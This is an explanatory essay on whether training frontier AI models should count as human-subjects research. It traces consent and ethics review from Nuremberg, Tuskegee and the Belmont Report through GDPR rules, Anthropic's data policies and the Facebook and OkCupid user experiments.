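# Should training a frontier AI model count as research? Consent, review and accountability

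## What frontier model training involves and why its classification matters

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models. During training, a computer program repeatedly adjusts a very large number of numerical settings inside the model until the model gets better at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Most of the texts come from people, as do many of the judgments about which of the model's answers are good.

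In most legal systems, a psychologist who recruits volunteers to study memory will normally need their consent and an ethics committee's approval, while a supermarket that studies its customers to increase sales usually doesn't need ethics approval. Training a frontier model has something in common with both, and whether it counts as research depends on the definition used. The answer affects whether people can refuse to take part and whether anyone outside the company reviews the plan beforehand.

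### One person's words, from forum to model

Imagine a woman in Lisbon, Ines, who has posted under her own name on a public epilepsy forum for ten years. She now uses a chatbot to draft letters and sometimes asks it about her medication. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the stages of training in a public notice, and Ines's words could be used in more than one of them.

Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, collects web pages that anyone can open without a password. It follows robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. The forum's owner can use that file, but Ines can keep her own posts out only by deleting them before the crawler arrives. Anthropic also buys datasets and uses openly available ones, so it could get a copy of the forum that way too. The company says it is not looking for information about particular people, though it collects names,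 contact details and biographical facts incidentally.

Next the company prepares the text by removing some repeated passages, splitting the rest into tokens (chunks often only a few characters long) and randomizing certain sequences. These steps make the finished model less likely to reproduce its training text word for word. Removing duplicates matters a good deal to Ines if twenty people on the forum quoted her account of a seizure.

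Pretraining comes next. It is the first and largest stage of training proper, in which the model learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web. Nobody at the company needs to read Ines's posts for this to happen. Anthropic writes that models do not store text as a database does. That seems a fair account of the mechanism, but the precautions against reproducing text would be pointless if it never happened. Ines can ask the company to delete or correct her data, but Anthropic warns that requests about the training dataset are complex and that it may not always be able to correct what a model writes about a person.

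A pretrained model continues text, as autocomplete does, and is not yet good at answering questions. To improve it, the company has the model write several answers to the same prompt, and human reviewers judge them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. In an archived privacy policy, Anthropic lists crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, as a source of its training data. Ines has no part in this stage. It affects the workers, who at least know about the job and get paid for it.

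Anthropic has changed its rules on training on chatbot conversations such as Ines's. An older version of its *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on users' conversations unless the company's systems had flagged them for safety review, the user had reported them as feedback, or the user had explicitly opted in. Under a 2025 change, the company would train on new chats and coding sessions unless users opted out, and would keep for five years the data of those who did not, as Field reported for the technology site The Verge in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, reads the version in force from January 2026 the same way, and adds that the company may train on flagged conversations and submitted feedback whatever the user's setting. Anthropic's training notice, however, lists conversations "where the user has opted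 into" this use. A consent rule would have to decide whether a person who never changed the setting has opted in.

Consumer software companies also run live tests, often called A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare how the groups behave. One group might get a chatbot that asks more follow-up questions while another gets a terser one, and the company could count how many people in each group return the next day. Anthropic's notice is about training data and does not list tests of this kind.

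After releasing a model, Anthropic sells access to it through its website, developer tools and business products, and may use the same training material again for newer versions. How long it keeps the material depends partly on how long the models built from it stay in service. So Anthropic could train a series of models on Ines's forum posts, with no closing date like the one a clinical study has.

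Four activities affect people: pretraining on web text, feedback from paid raters, training on user conversations, and live tests on users. The company's relationship with the people affected is very different in each. In pretraining, it has no contact with Ines and may not know she exists. It hires its raters and gives them instructions. It has an account and a settings page for each chatbot user, so it could easily ask permission. In a live test, it deliberately changes what someone experiences to see the effect, which most people would call an experiment. An argument that works for one of the four may well fail for another. In common use, "training" covers the first three activities and only sometimes the last.

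### Two bodies of rules and one word

In the United States, the main regulation on research with people is the Common Rule (45 CFR 46, subpart A), which protects participants in federally funded research and draws on the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that should hold beyond the case studied. A human subject is a living person whom an investigator studies through interaction, intervention or identifiable private information. Unless an exemption applies, research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants and checks how the investigators will obtain consent. Elsewhere, such a body is usually called a research ethics committee.

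The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data, and the United Kingdom has its own version. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. That includes a forum post under Ines's real name, and may include one under a nickname if the details identify her. The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as the controller of its training data for people in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and its American parent company for everyone else. A controller needs a legal basis for each use, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows use without consent when the controller's interest outweighs the interests of the people concerned.

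Classifying a project as research adds duties under research ethics rules but relaxes some under the GDPR. The Common Rule applies only once a project is classed as research on human subjects, and it then requires review and consent. The GDPR regulates the handling of data, so it already applies to a company that handles Ines's posts for any purpose, but it loosens some duties for research in return for safeguards. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI mainly as a product, exempts systems and models that exist solely for scientific research.

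*Comment on Guidelines 1/2026 on Processing of Personal Data* (Manab, 2026), a submission to the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, describes several ways the law relaxes its rules for scientific research. Normally a controller that collected data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. The law presumes that scientific research is compatible, so if training counted as research, a company that had collected Ines's chats to answer them could more easily justify reusing them for training. A controller must also normally delete or anonymize data it no longer needs for the original purpose, but there is an exception for research. And when a controller relies on legitimate interest, the Board's draft guidelines of April 2026 treat genuine scientific research as beneficial to the whole of society, which counts in the controller's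 favor. Manab objects that the Board never addresses whether training a model can qualify as scientific research. The guidelines' only AI example is a start-up that checks an existing model for bias.

For research ethics, paid raters are the clearest example of what the research label would add. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023), by a Google DeepMind researcher, reports an unsettled debate over whether raters are research participants. The Association for Computational Linguistics' checklist for authors distinguishes annotators from human subjects. McKee thinks the protections that come with participant status are a strong argument for including raters, since some read disturbing material so that chatbots will not produce it for other people. However, McKee leaves the decision to the field.

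Those protections may be weaker in practice than on paper. McKee also counted how often papers at two large AI conferences reported them. Of 304 papers with human participants at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, 54% reported independent ethical review and 44% reported consent. Of 534 such papers at AAAI between 2021 and 2023, 10% reported review and 3% reported consent. Some authors may have obtained approval without mentioning it. Still, they were submitting their work as research, and a training run that produces a product and no paper is even less likely to prompt anyone to ask about a review board.

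A developer therefore has a reason to call training research when a data protection authority is asking and to avoid the label when an ethics committee might ask. Manab writes that developers in multiple jurisdictions have argued that training is scientific research, or close to it, in order to use the GDPR's lighter rules, but names no company or case, so it is hard to say how common the argument is. A company that took both positions would not necessarily be contradicting itself, because "research" in the Common Rule and "scientific research" in the GDPR are separate legal terms with separate tests, and one activity could meet the second and fail the first. The Common Rule also applies mainly to federally funded research, so a company that pays for its own training run may fall outside it whatever it calls the run. It looks harder to defend a company that takes the GDPR's lighter treatment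 of research while nobody supplies the scrutiny that ordinarily comes with research.

### How the laboratories describe themselves

Even within one company, "research" can mean several things, so the companies' own language does not settle whether training counts as research. Anthropic opens its training notice by calling itself "an AI safety and research company". Its later list of uses of personal information includes "Research and publishing what we learn" as a separate entry from pretraining and refining the model. That entry covers studies of how models behave, which safety techniques work, and how AI affects society. This suggests a distinction between building models and studying them. Yet the entry appears in a list of the stages of training, and Anthropic writes that it may use any of the personal information it has described for any of those stages.

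Anthropic uses the word "research" differently in its privacy documents. In a summary of changes to its policy, "research" means studies, surveys and interviews that people choose to join, while conversations are used to "improve" its models. But in the part of an archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* that deals with European legal bases, the company lists among its legitimate interests "research and development, including developing new products and features", which covers ordinary product work. The older policy that ruled out most training on chats put "conduct research" on the same line as improving the service and listed the training of models separately. These differences need not be strategic. People in software companies do talk this way, and the same list of legitimate interests includes improving products, so the company does not obviously need the research label to claim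 a legal basis, though it would still gain from the other relaxations.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022 as a free "research preview", saying it wanted to collect feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It used the same phrase for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In practice the phrase works more like "beta", a warning that the product is unfinished, although gathering users' reactions to learn about a system sounds like a study. People who sign up accept terms of service, as with any other app.

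OpenAI's statements of purpose changed over the same period. Manab compares the company's 2018 Charter with "Our Principles", which its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The 2026 text keeps the mission of benefiting all of humanity but has no equivalent promise. Manab takes this as a sign of declining independence from commercial pressure, a factor in the European guidelines, and also quotes a line about needing to "marshal substantial resources" as fundraising language. The quoted line is weak evidence, because OpenAI used nearly the same words in the Charter. The missing promise is better evidence, though of a change in the company's stated commitments, and a regulator could learn little from it about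 what happened to anyone's data in a particular training run.

A share prospectus is a useful check here because a company can be sued over what it tells investors. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, Anthropic gives its industry code as 7372, prepackaged software. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. "Development" and "maintenance" are engineering terms, but elsewhere in the filing the company also describes its aim to "open new frontiers of discovery" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

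Company accounts give little help in deciding whether training counts as research. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and expenses of $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. These categories group spending by what was bought, so they do not separate training a model from serving paying customers. Even a figure for research and development would prove little, because accountants use that category for both the search for new knowledge and the design of new products. A carmaker can include the design of a new gearbox in it, but that does not make its drivers research subjects.

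Franzen also reports, citing the prospectus, that the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic an investigative demand in October 2026 for information on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. The demand does not establish wrongdoing. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and its demand concerns Anthropic as a seller with customers.

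## How research was separated from medical and commercial practice

For most of the history of medicine, doctors tried out remedies on their patients, and no separate rules governed the practice. When patients sued, in England in 1767 and in the United States in 1871, the courts treated experimentation as a form of malpractice. Well into the twentieth century, American judges generally held that a doctor experimented "at his peril" and was liable for any harm. *Report on Charge III*, a 1973 study for the federal government by Katz, Brown and colleagues, describes how this position gradually softened. In 1935 the Supreme Court of Michigan accepted that medicine needed some experiments to progress, so long as the patient knew and consented and the doctor did not depart too radically from accepted procedure.

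### Nuremberg, Helsinki and Tuskegee

After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The judges' ruling listed ten conditions for a permissible experiment, now called *The Nuremberg Code* (1947). The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The subject must know the experiment's nature, duration, purpose, methods and expected hazards. Everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of that consent and cannot safely delegate that duty. The experiment must also be expected to produce results that benefit society and that no other method could provide, and the subject must be free to stop.

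The Nuremberg judges did not define where treatment ends and experiment begins. They had little need to, since nobody could mistake what happened in the camps for treatment. Katz and colleagues think the cruelty of those experiments weakened the Code's influence because it hid milder versions of the same problems that had been present in medical research from the beginning.

Doctors often study a treatment while giving it, so they needed a way to tell research from care. The *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), written by the World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' associations, divided clinical research by whether it was meant to benefit the patient. In research that was "essentially therapeutic", a doctor should obtain consent "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". In purely scientific research, the doctor could not proceed without the subject's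 free and informed consent, normally in writing, and the subject could withdraw at any time. The weakness of this division is that a doctor who believes in a new drug will tend to see a trial of it as therapy, and so apply the looser consent rule.

The association dropped this division in 2000. It adopted the current version in October 2024 after a 30-month process, according to the World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024). The new text treats consent as a continuing process, calls for more engagement with the communities that researchers study, and asks everyone involved in medical research to follow its principles, where earlier versions mainly addressed physicians. It also allows doctors to sometimes give a patient an unproven treatment outside a trial, but never as a way around the protections for research participants.

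In the United States, pressure for a law came mostly from one study. In 1932 the federal Public Health Service began observing 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, 399 of whom had syphilis, to record the natural course of the disease. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and gave them free examinations, meals and burial insurance. Penicillin was the treatment of choice by 1943, but the researchers never offered it. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press reported on it.

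The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) found no written protocol and no evidence of informed consent. Papers had described men coming forward voluntarily for examination, but the panel wrote, "Submitting voluntarily is not informed consent." It also found that in the early 1940s the local draft board had agreed to leave 256 named men off its list of draftees needing treatment so that the study could continue. In 1969 a committee made up almost entirely of medical people met for three hours and ten minutes and favored continuing the study. Jay Katz, a Yale physician and law teacher on the panel, wrote in a separate statement, *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*, that the researchers had "exploited, manipulated, and deceived" the men.

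The men in the Tuskegee study thought they were patients, so they had no chance to refuse to be research subjects. The lack of rules was only part of the problem. The Public Health Service, which ran the study, had required committee review of its own research since 1967, as Katz and colleagues note.

### Levine and the invention of "generalizable knowledge"

Before 1974, review depended on novelty. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (now the Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS) required review of any activity that might harm a subject and went beyond the "established and accepted methods" for meeting that person's needs. Katz and colleagues asked whose acceptance counted. Doctors disagree about when a treatment becomes established, so under this test a committee in the 1940s would have had to decide when penicillin became established before it could say whether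 withholding it was an experiment.

Katz raised a related problem in 1973, at Senate hearings chaired by Edward Kennedy. He testified that some investigators had begun to call their studies therapy because the guidelines did not apply to therapy. According to *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012), Katz was the only witness in five months to speak of "boundaries" between research and therapy. The word reappears in the National Research Act of July 1974, in which Congress set up an eleven-member National Commission and told it to consider the boundaries between research on human subjects and "the accepted and routine practice of medicine". So a worry about relabeling lay behind the distinction from the start, though in 1973 research was being relabeled as therapy and not the reverse.

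The commissioners gave the task to a consultant, the physician Robert Levine. In a paper of July 1975, Levine told them that sharp definitions were unnecessary and that it was impossible to divide everything health professionals do into two categories that never overlap. People could reasonably disagree about whether some activities were research at all. Other activities combined research with practice, and sometimes subjects were likely to mistake research for treatment, as the Tuskegee men had. Levine's papers also gave the commissioners a range of hard examples, including experimental changes to part of a health system to make it better or more efficient, and a case of this kind arose in Michigan thirty years later.

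Levine at first defined research by its aim, gaining new knowledge, and by its methods. But a doctor who orders a blood test also seeks new knowledge by a recognized method, though only about one patient. The commissioners therefore added the condition that the knowledge be "generalizable", meaning the kind found in theories, principles and statements of relationships. In February 1976, at the Smithsonian's Belmont conference center, a subcommittee under the physician Donald Seldin wrote three drafts and dropped Levine's view that research and accepted practice could not be separated. The drafters now held that the two might occur together but were different things, not points on one scale. Levine came to agree.

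The final wording is in the Belmont Report, which the department published in April 1979. The commissioners used "practice" for interventions that:

- aim solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client, and
- have a reasonable expectation of success.

The Belmont Report defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis, permit conclusions, and so develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A researcher usually sets out the objective and the steps for reaching it in a formal protocol.

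If the neurologist treating Ines, the woman with epilepsy, raises the dose of her medication and watches what happens, that is practice, even if the neurologist learns a great deal about her. Assigning half the clinic's patients to the higher dose to find out which dose works better for people with epilepsy is research, even if every patient gets good care. When an activity combines practice and research, the commissioners' general rule is that "any element of research" is enough to require review.

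The commissioners said that being new, untested or different does not by itself put a procedure "in the category of research". A surgeon who invents an operation for one desperate patient departs from accepted practice but is not necessarily doing research. The commissioners did want radically new procedures to be formally researched at an early stage, but they left it to committees overseeing medical practice to insist on this. A surgeon could therefore keep using a new procedure for some time without going before a review board.

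The definition of practice was weaker than the definition of research. Vaccination is partly meant to protect other people, and blood donation is entirely for someone else's benefit, so neither fits a definition based on the individual's benefit. In April 1978, near the end of their work, the staff inserted the words "for the most part" before the definition of practice and added a footnote on such cases. Beauchamp and Saghai report that the commissioners considered the concept of practice a morass but thought they could leave it that way, because a review board only needed to recognize research.

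The record suggests that the commissioners left medical practice alone for reasons other than its safety. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the staff, thought Congress was wrong to suppose that research was inherently riskier, and others agreed that an untested therapy might expose a patient to more danger than a careful study. The commissioners wanted better oversight of medical practice, but they stopped short of proposing regulation because their mandate did not cover it and organized medicine would have fought it. Robert Cooke, one of the commissioners, said that if the bill had covered medical practice, "this Commission never would have been born". The line between research and practice therefore reflects whom Congress could regulate in 1974 as well as what people needed protection from, which matters to anyone who treats the absence of review as evidence that an activity is harmless.

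Beauchamp and Saghai point out that the new criterion, "generalizable knowledge", received little debate. The commissioners did not analyze it closely, and the two philosophers found no careful analysis in later regulations or in the bioethics literature up to 2012. The commissioners compared research with medicine, as Congress had asked, and did not consider ordinary commerce. In a footnote, they declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left it to a successor body.

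### From the Belmont test to the Common Rule

The department wrote the new phrase into its regulations in 1981. Fifteen federal agencies adopted the same text in 1991, which is why it is called the Common Rule. The 1991 definition kept the commissioners' test, required the investigation to be systematic, and explicitly included "research development, testing and evaluation".

The Belmont commissioners described both research and practice, but the regulation defines only research. A doctor whose work falls outside that definition still has duties to the patient, which the commissioners could take for granted when they left practice out. A company that studies its customers may also fall outside the definition, but it does not owe them anything like a doctor's loyalty. The regulation does not require activities other than research to serve the people they affect, so a supermarket that studies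 its shoppers to sell more does not have to show that it is acting for their good.

For years the definition also affected people whom hardly anyone had meant to regulate, such as oral historians. The Oral History Association's *Oral History, Human Subjects, and Institutional Review Boards* observed that most review boards and most oral historians assumed recorded interviews were research because they involved contact with living people, even though interviews did not quite fit the definition. A historian who wanted to ask a retired miner about a strike might therefore need a review board's approval.

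When the agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, they listed activities that do not count as research:

| Excluded activity | Scope of the exclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Scholarship and journalism | Oral history, biography, legal research and similar work that focuses directly on the specific people the information is about |
| Public health surveillance | Work that a public health authority conducts, supports or authorizes, such as tracking an outbreak |
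| Criminal justice | Collecting and analyzing information for a criminal justice agency, as law or a court order allows, solely for criminal justice purposes |
| National security | Authorized operations in support of intelligence, defense or homeland security |

Product development and market research are not on the list. In 2015 the agencies also proposed excluding some internal program improvement and quality improvement work, but they left that exclusion out of the final rule. A company that claims its activity is not research therefore has to rely on the general definition, and the dispute is usually about what the activity was designed to do. HHS's advisory committee on research protections considered that question for AI tools in 2022.

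### Why the rule follows federal money

In the National Research Act, Congress required each entity that "applies for a grant or contract" under the public health statute for research on human subjects to assure the government that it had a review board. The provision placed no requirement on organizations that did not apply. Attaching a condition to a grant is much easier than claiming authority over everyone who might study a person, and the government was already paying for a large share of medical research.

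People at the time knew that this left a gap. Katz and colleagues had urged Congress to create a permanent National Human Investigation Board, independent of the department, because they doubted that an agency that conducted and paid for so much research could regulate it impartially. They wrote that the board's authority should ideally cover all research, including research without federal support, though they warned of "major jurisdictional problems". Congress instead created a temporary commission and instructed it to study whether subjects of research outside the department's regulations needed a protective mechanism and, if so, to recommend one.

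Universities and hospitals often reviewed research even when the law did not require it. One survey that Katz and colleagues cite found that about 85% of review committees already examined all clinical research at their institutions, whoever funded it. Once a hospital has a committee, sending it every study is simpler than sorting studies by funder. A company with no grants has no such committee and no established practice of sending its studies for review.

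Drugs were the large exception. In 1962 Congress amended the drug laws after the thalidomide disaster, and National Academies historians record that the amendments required the consent of people taking part in tests of investigational drugs, with some exemptions. The Food and Drug Administration's rules apply whether or not the government pays for the test, so a private drug company must get a review board's approval before testing a new pill on volunteers. Congress extended similar controls to medical devices in 1976. These rules depend on the product being tested, so private ownership alone never exempted a study. Most commercial studies fell outside the rules because they involved neither federal money nor a drug or device.

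In 2001 the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, in a text printed in the Federal Register, judged the existing protections "no longer sufficient". It recommended legislation to cover both publicly and privately sponsored research, but Congress did not pass such legislation.

In July 2011 HHS suggested the more modest step of applying the Common Rule to all human subjects research at any American institution that received some federal money for such research. In September 2015 the agencies formally proposed covering only clinical trials at those institutions, meaning studies that assign people to an intervention to evaluate its effect on health, and excluded trials that the Food and Drug Administration already regulated. After public comment, the agencies dropped this narrower extension from the final rule of January 2017.

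The country's loss was limited. The 2015 text would have extended the rule to a university's privately funded trial of, say, a new counseling method. It would not have covered a software company with no federal research grants, or most tests of whether users click a button. Only the 2001 recommendation or the wider ambition of 1973 would have reached such a company, and then only if its work met the definition of research.

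### The intensive-care checklist in Michigan

Peter Pronovost, a critical care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to reduce the bloodstream infections that patients get from catheters in large veins. With a federal grant, his team and Michigan's hospital association persuaded more than a hundred intensive care units to follow five familiar steps: wash hands, cover the patient fully with sterile drapes and wear protective clothing, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and take out catheters that are no longer needed. Hospitals reported their infection rates to the team, which published the results in 2006. The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months.

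The Johns Hopkins review board had decided that the project was exempt from review. After a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections, which enforces the Common Rule for HHS, ruled in 2007 that the board was wrong. It found that the team had changed patients' care and systematically gathered data to learn whether the change worked, intending other hospitals to benefit. Under the ruling, the project needed a full review board decision, and the participating hospitals had to obtain consent or a proper waiver of it. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande attacked the ruling in *The New York Times* that December, and many other doctors also objected.

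In February 2008 the office announced that Michigan's hospitals could keep using the checklist without review because they were now applying the study's findings and no longer studying the steps. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for a quick review and a waiver of consent.

The office had a fair case both times under the letter of the Belmont Report. The team wanted knowledge that would apply beyond Michigan, and the report calls for review of any activity with an element of research. But a patient in one of these units would have received the same care from the same nurses whether the project was called research or practice. Every step on the checklist was already good practice, and the patient's risk fell. A hospital that imposed the checklist without measuring anything would have needed no approval, so the rule gave hospitals a reason to avoid finding out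 whether their improvements worked.

I don't think the Michigan case shows that review is pointless. Another experiment on hospital routines, such as cutting the number of night nurses to see whether anyone is harmed, could put patients in serious danger, and its designers might also call it quality improvement. But the case does show that the test classifies activities by what their organizers hope to learn, which is a poor guide to how much danger anyone is in. The office later advised that an intention to publish does not by itself turn quality improvement into research. That is sensible, but the test still depends on what organizers hope to learn.

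### Patient records at the Royal Free hospital

British health law instead distinguishes direct care from research. Staff may normally share a patient's records for direct care without asking each time, on the assumption that patients who seek treatment expect this. But using identifiable records for research generally requires consent or special approval.

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital group, agreed to give DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill. The app applied a formula the National Health Service already used, so it involved no machine learning at this stage. The partners treated the transfer as direct care. After *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the transfer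 in 2016, they argued that any patient might develop the condition and that doctors needed a patient's history to interpret a new blood test.

This argument has some merit, because a doctor using a finished version of Streams would be caring for the patient on the screen. But DeepMind received the records before the app was in use, and the partners were using them to check that it worked safely. Fiona Caldicott, the government's independent adviser on patient confidentiality, concluded that the transfer was meant to test the app, so implied consent was not an appropriate basis for it.

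In July 2017 Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who enforced UK data protection law, found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. Patients would not reasonably have expected the trust to use their records in this way, and it had not told them enough to let them object. She also doubted that testing an app required 1.6 million records.

Denham, the British regulator, did not have to decide whether the tests were research, because she asked what the patients had been led to expect. The tests are hard to classify under the Belmont Report. Checking that an app works safely is not done for the good of the people whose old records are used, and it may not produce generalizable knowledge either. An American reviewer who began with the definition of research might have looked no further.

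She imposed no fine, but the trust signed an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, assess the effect on privacy, and commission an audit. The finding was against the trust alone, because it was the data controller and DeepMind was legally a supplier acting on its instructions. DeepMind nevertheless admitted publicly that it had concentrated on what doctors and nurses wanted and had thought too little about its accountability to patients.

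## The disputes over experiments on social media and chatbot users

Online platforms have much weaker obligations to their users than hospitals have to their patients, and they constantly run live tests because these cost little. Few people outside the industry took notice of this until June 2014, when three researchers published a paper on one of Facebook's experiments in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading scientific journal.

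### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Psychologists use the term "emotional contagion" for the way people pick up the moods of those around them. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether it also happens through text alone, and whether, as a rival theory holds, friends' good news online makes people feel worse by comparison. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook. Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was his doctoral student at the time of the experiment.

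The researchers used the News Feed, where Facebook users see their friends' posts. A ranking program already chose which posts to show, since most people's friends write more than anyone can read. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. It withheld some posts containing a positive word from one group, and some posts containing a negative word from another. A standard word-counting program identified the posts, so no researcher read them. Each such post had a chance of between 10% and 90% of being left out on a given visit, depending on the user's ID number. The post stayed on the friend's own page, and Facebook did not alter direct messages.

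Each experimental group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Separate control groups were needed because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative ones, so holding back positive posts removed about twice as many posts from a feed. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted during the week, and the researchers measured what share of their words was positive or negative.

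The changes were tiny. When Facebook held back positive posts, the share of positive words people wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it held back negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Cohen's d, which compares a difference with the ordinary variation between people, ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. People also wrote less when their feeds had less emotion in them, by 3.3% when Facebook held back positive posts and 0.3% when it held back negative ones.

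Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects add up on a network of Facebook's size, to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. It is less clear that these reflected changes in mood, because nobody asked the users how they felt. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may keep good news back out of tact, and a program that counts positive words scores "not happy" as positive. The study is therefore weak evidence that Facebook made anyone sad, though this did little to calm people who objected to the attempt.

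According to the article's only sentence on consent, the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy because no researcher had seen any text, and all users had given "informed consent for this research" by agreeing to that policy. The version of the policy in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research", which Facebook added later. It explained how Facebook used the information it received about people, but did not mention changing what they saw in order to study them. Facebook gave users no description of the study and no way to decline, and some of them may have been minors.

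### Who was supposed to review it

Cornell had promised to apply the Common Rule to all its research on human subjects, whoever funded it, so the rule's federal funding condition would not have exempted the study from review. Cornell's review board nevertheless decided that no review was required. The university said that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, never users' data, so he was not "directly engaged in human research".

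James Grimmelmann, a law professor then at the University of Maryland, compared the accounts in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on his blog, The Laboratorium. The accounts do not fit together well. According to Cornell, Hancock and Guillory took part in initial discussions, analyzed results and helped to write the article, but the article credits all three authors with designing the research. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the article for PNAS, said the authors had told her that Cornell's board approved the study on the grounds that it used a pre-existing dataset. She had chaired a review board for ten years and thought the journal should not second-guess Cornell's.

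There was an argument for each of these decisions. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer who became Grimmelmann's main opponent in the dispute, agreed with Cornell that federal policy did not require its board to review the study. But because of these decisions, no one outside Facebook examined the plan before 689,003 people became part of the experiment. A former member of the company's data science team said that no board inside Facebook reviewed experiments run for internal purposes either, and that lawyers and press officers got involved when someone wanted to publish.

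In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern* to the article. Verma accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not stop the Cornell researchers from using them. He still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the article.

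### OkCupid's experiments

Later that month Christian Rudder, a founder of the dating site OkCupid, published a blog post titled "We Experiment On Human Beings!" Rudder defended Facebook by saying that every website experiments on its users, and he described three of OkCupid's own experiments. The site hid all profile photos for several hours one day in January 2013. People replied to first messages more often than usual, and when the photos came back many of the conversations stopped. In another experiment OkCupid hid the text of some profiles and found that this made almost no difference to how other users rated them.

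The last experiment caused most of the anger. OkCupid gives each pair of users a match percentage based on their answers to questions. In the experiment, it told pairs whose true score was 30% that they scored 90%. The chance that a first message would lead to an exchange of at least four messages rose from 10% to 17%. For pairs who really scored 90% and were told so, it was 20%. OkCupid told the users their correct scores afterwards.

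The result was useful to OkCupid because it suggested that much of the matching formula's effect came from people's belief in it. But to get it, OkCupid made false statements to paying and non-paying customers about the matches they came to the site for. Facebook had changed the mix of genuine posts in a feed that never showed every post. The debate that followed paired the two cases, although a rule against lying to customers would have prohibited OkCupid's experiment without mentioning research.

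The Federal Trade Commission eventually pursued OkCupid over data sharing rather than its experiments. In 2026 it announced a settlement of allegations that the company had given users' photos, locations and demographic details to Clarifai, an AI company in which an OkCupid founder had invested. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the Commission based its case on OkCupid's privacy notice, which had not disclosed the sharing.

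### Grimmelmann's case and the Maryland statute

Grimmelmann's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015) examines when such experiments count as research involving people, what informed consent requires, and who has to review the plans. The Facebook study clearly meets the Common Rule's definition of research because the researchers had a hypothesis about human emotion, assigned users at random, altered what they saw, and published the results in a scientific journal.

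Accepting a website's terms also falls far short of consent under the Common Rule, which requires researchers to tell people the study's purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks, and that they may refuse. Grimmelmann's position would still allow some experiments without full consent, because a review board can waive or alter consent when the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise. A board might well have approved the Facebook experiment on condition that the company told users afterwards.

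Grimmelmann's most urgent worry was "IRB laundering", his term for a regulated institution avoiding both review and consent by handing enough of the work to an unregulated one. By Cornell's reasoning, a university psychologist could design an experiment that no board would approve, have a company run it, and analyze the results.

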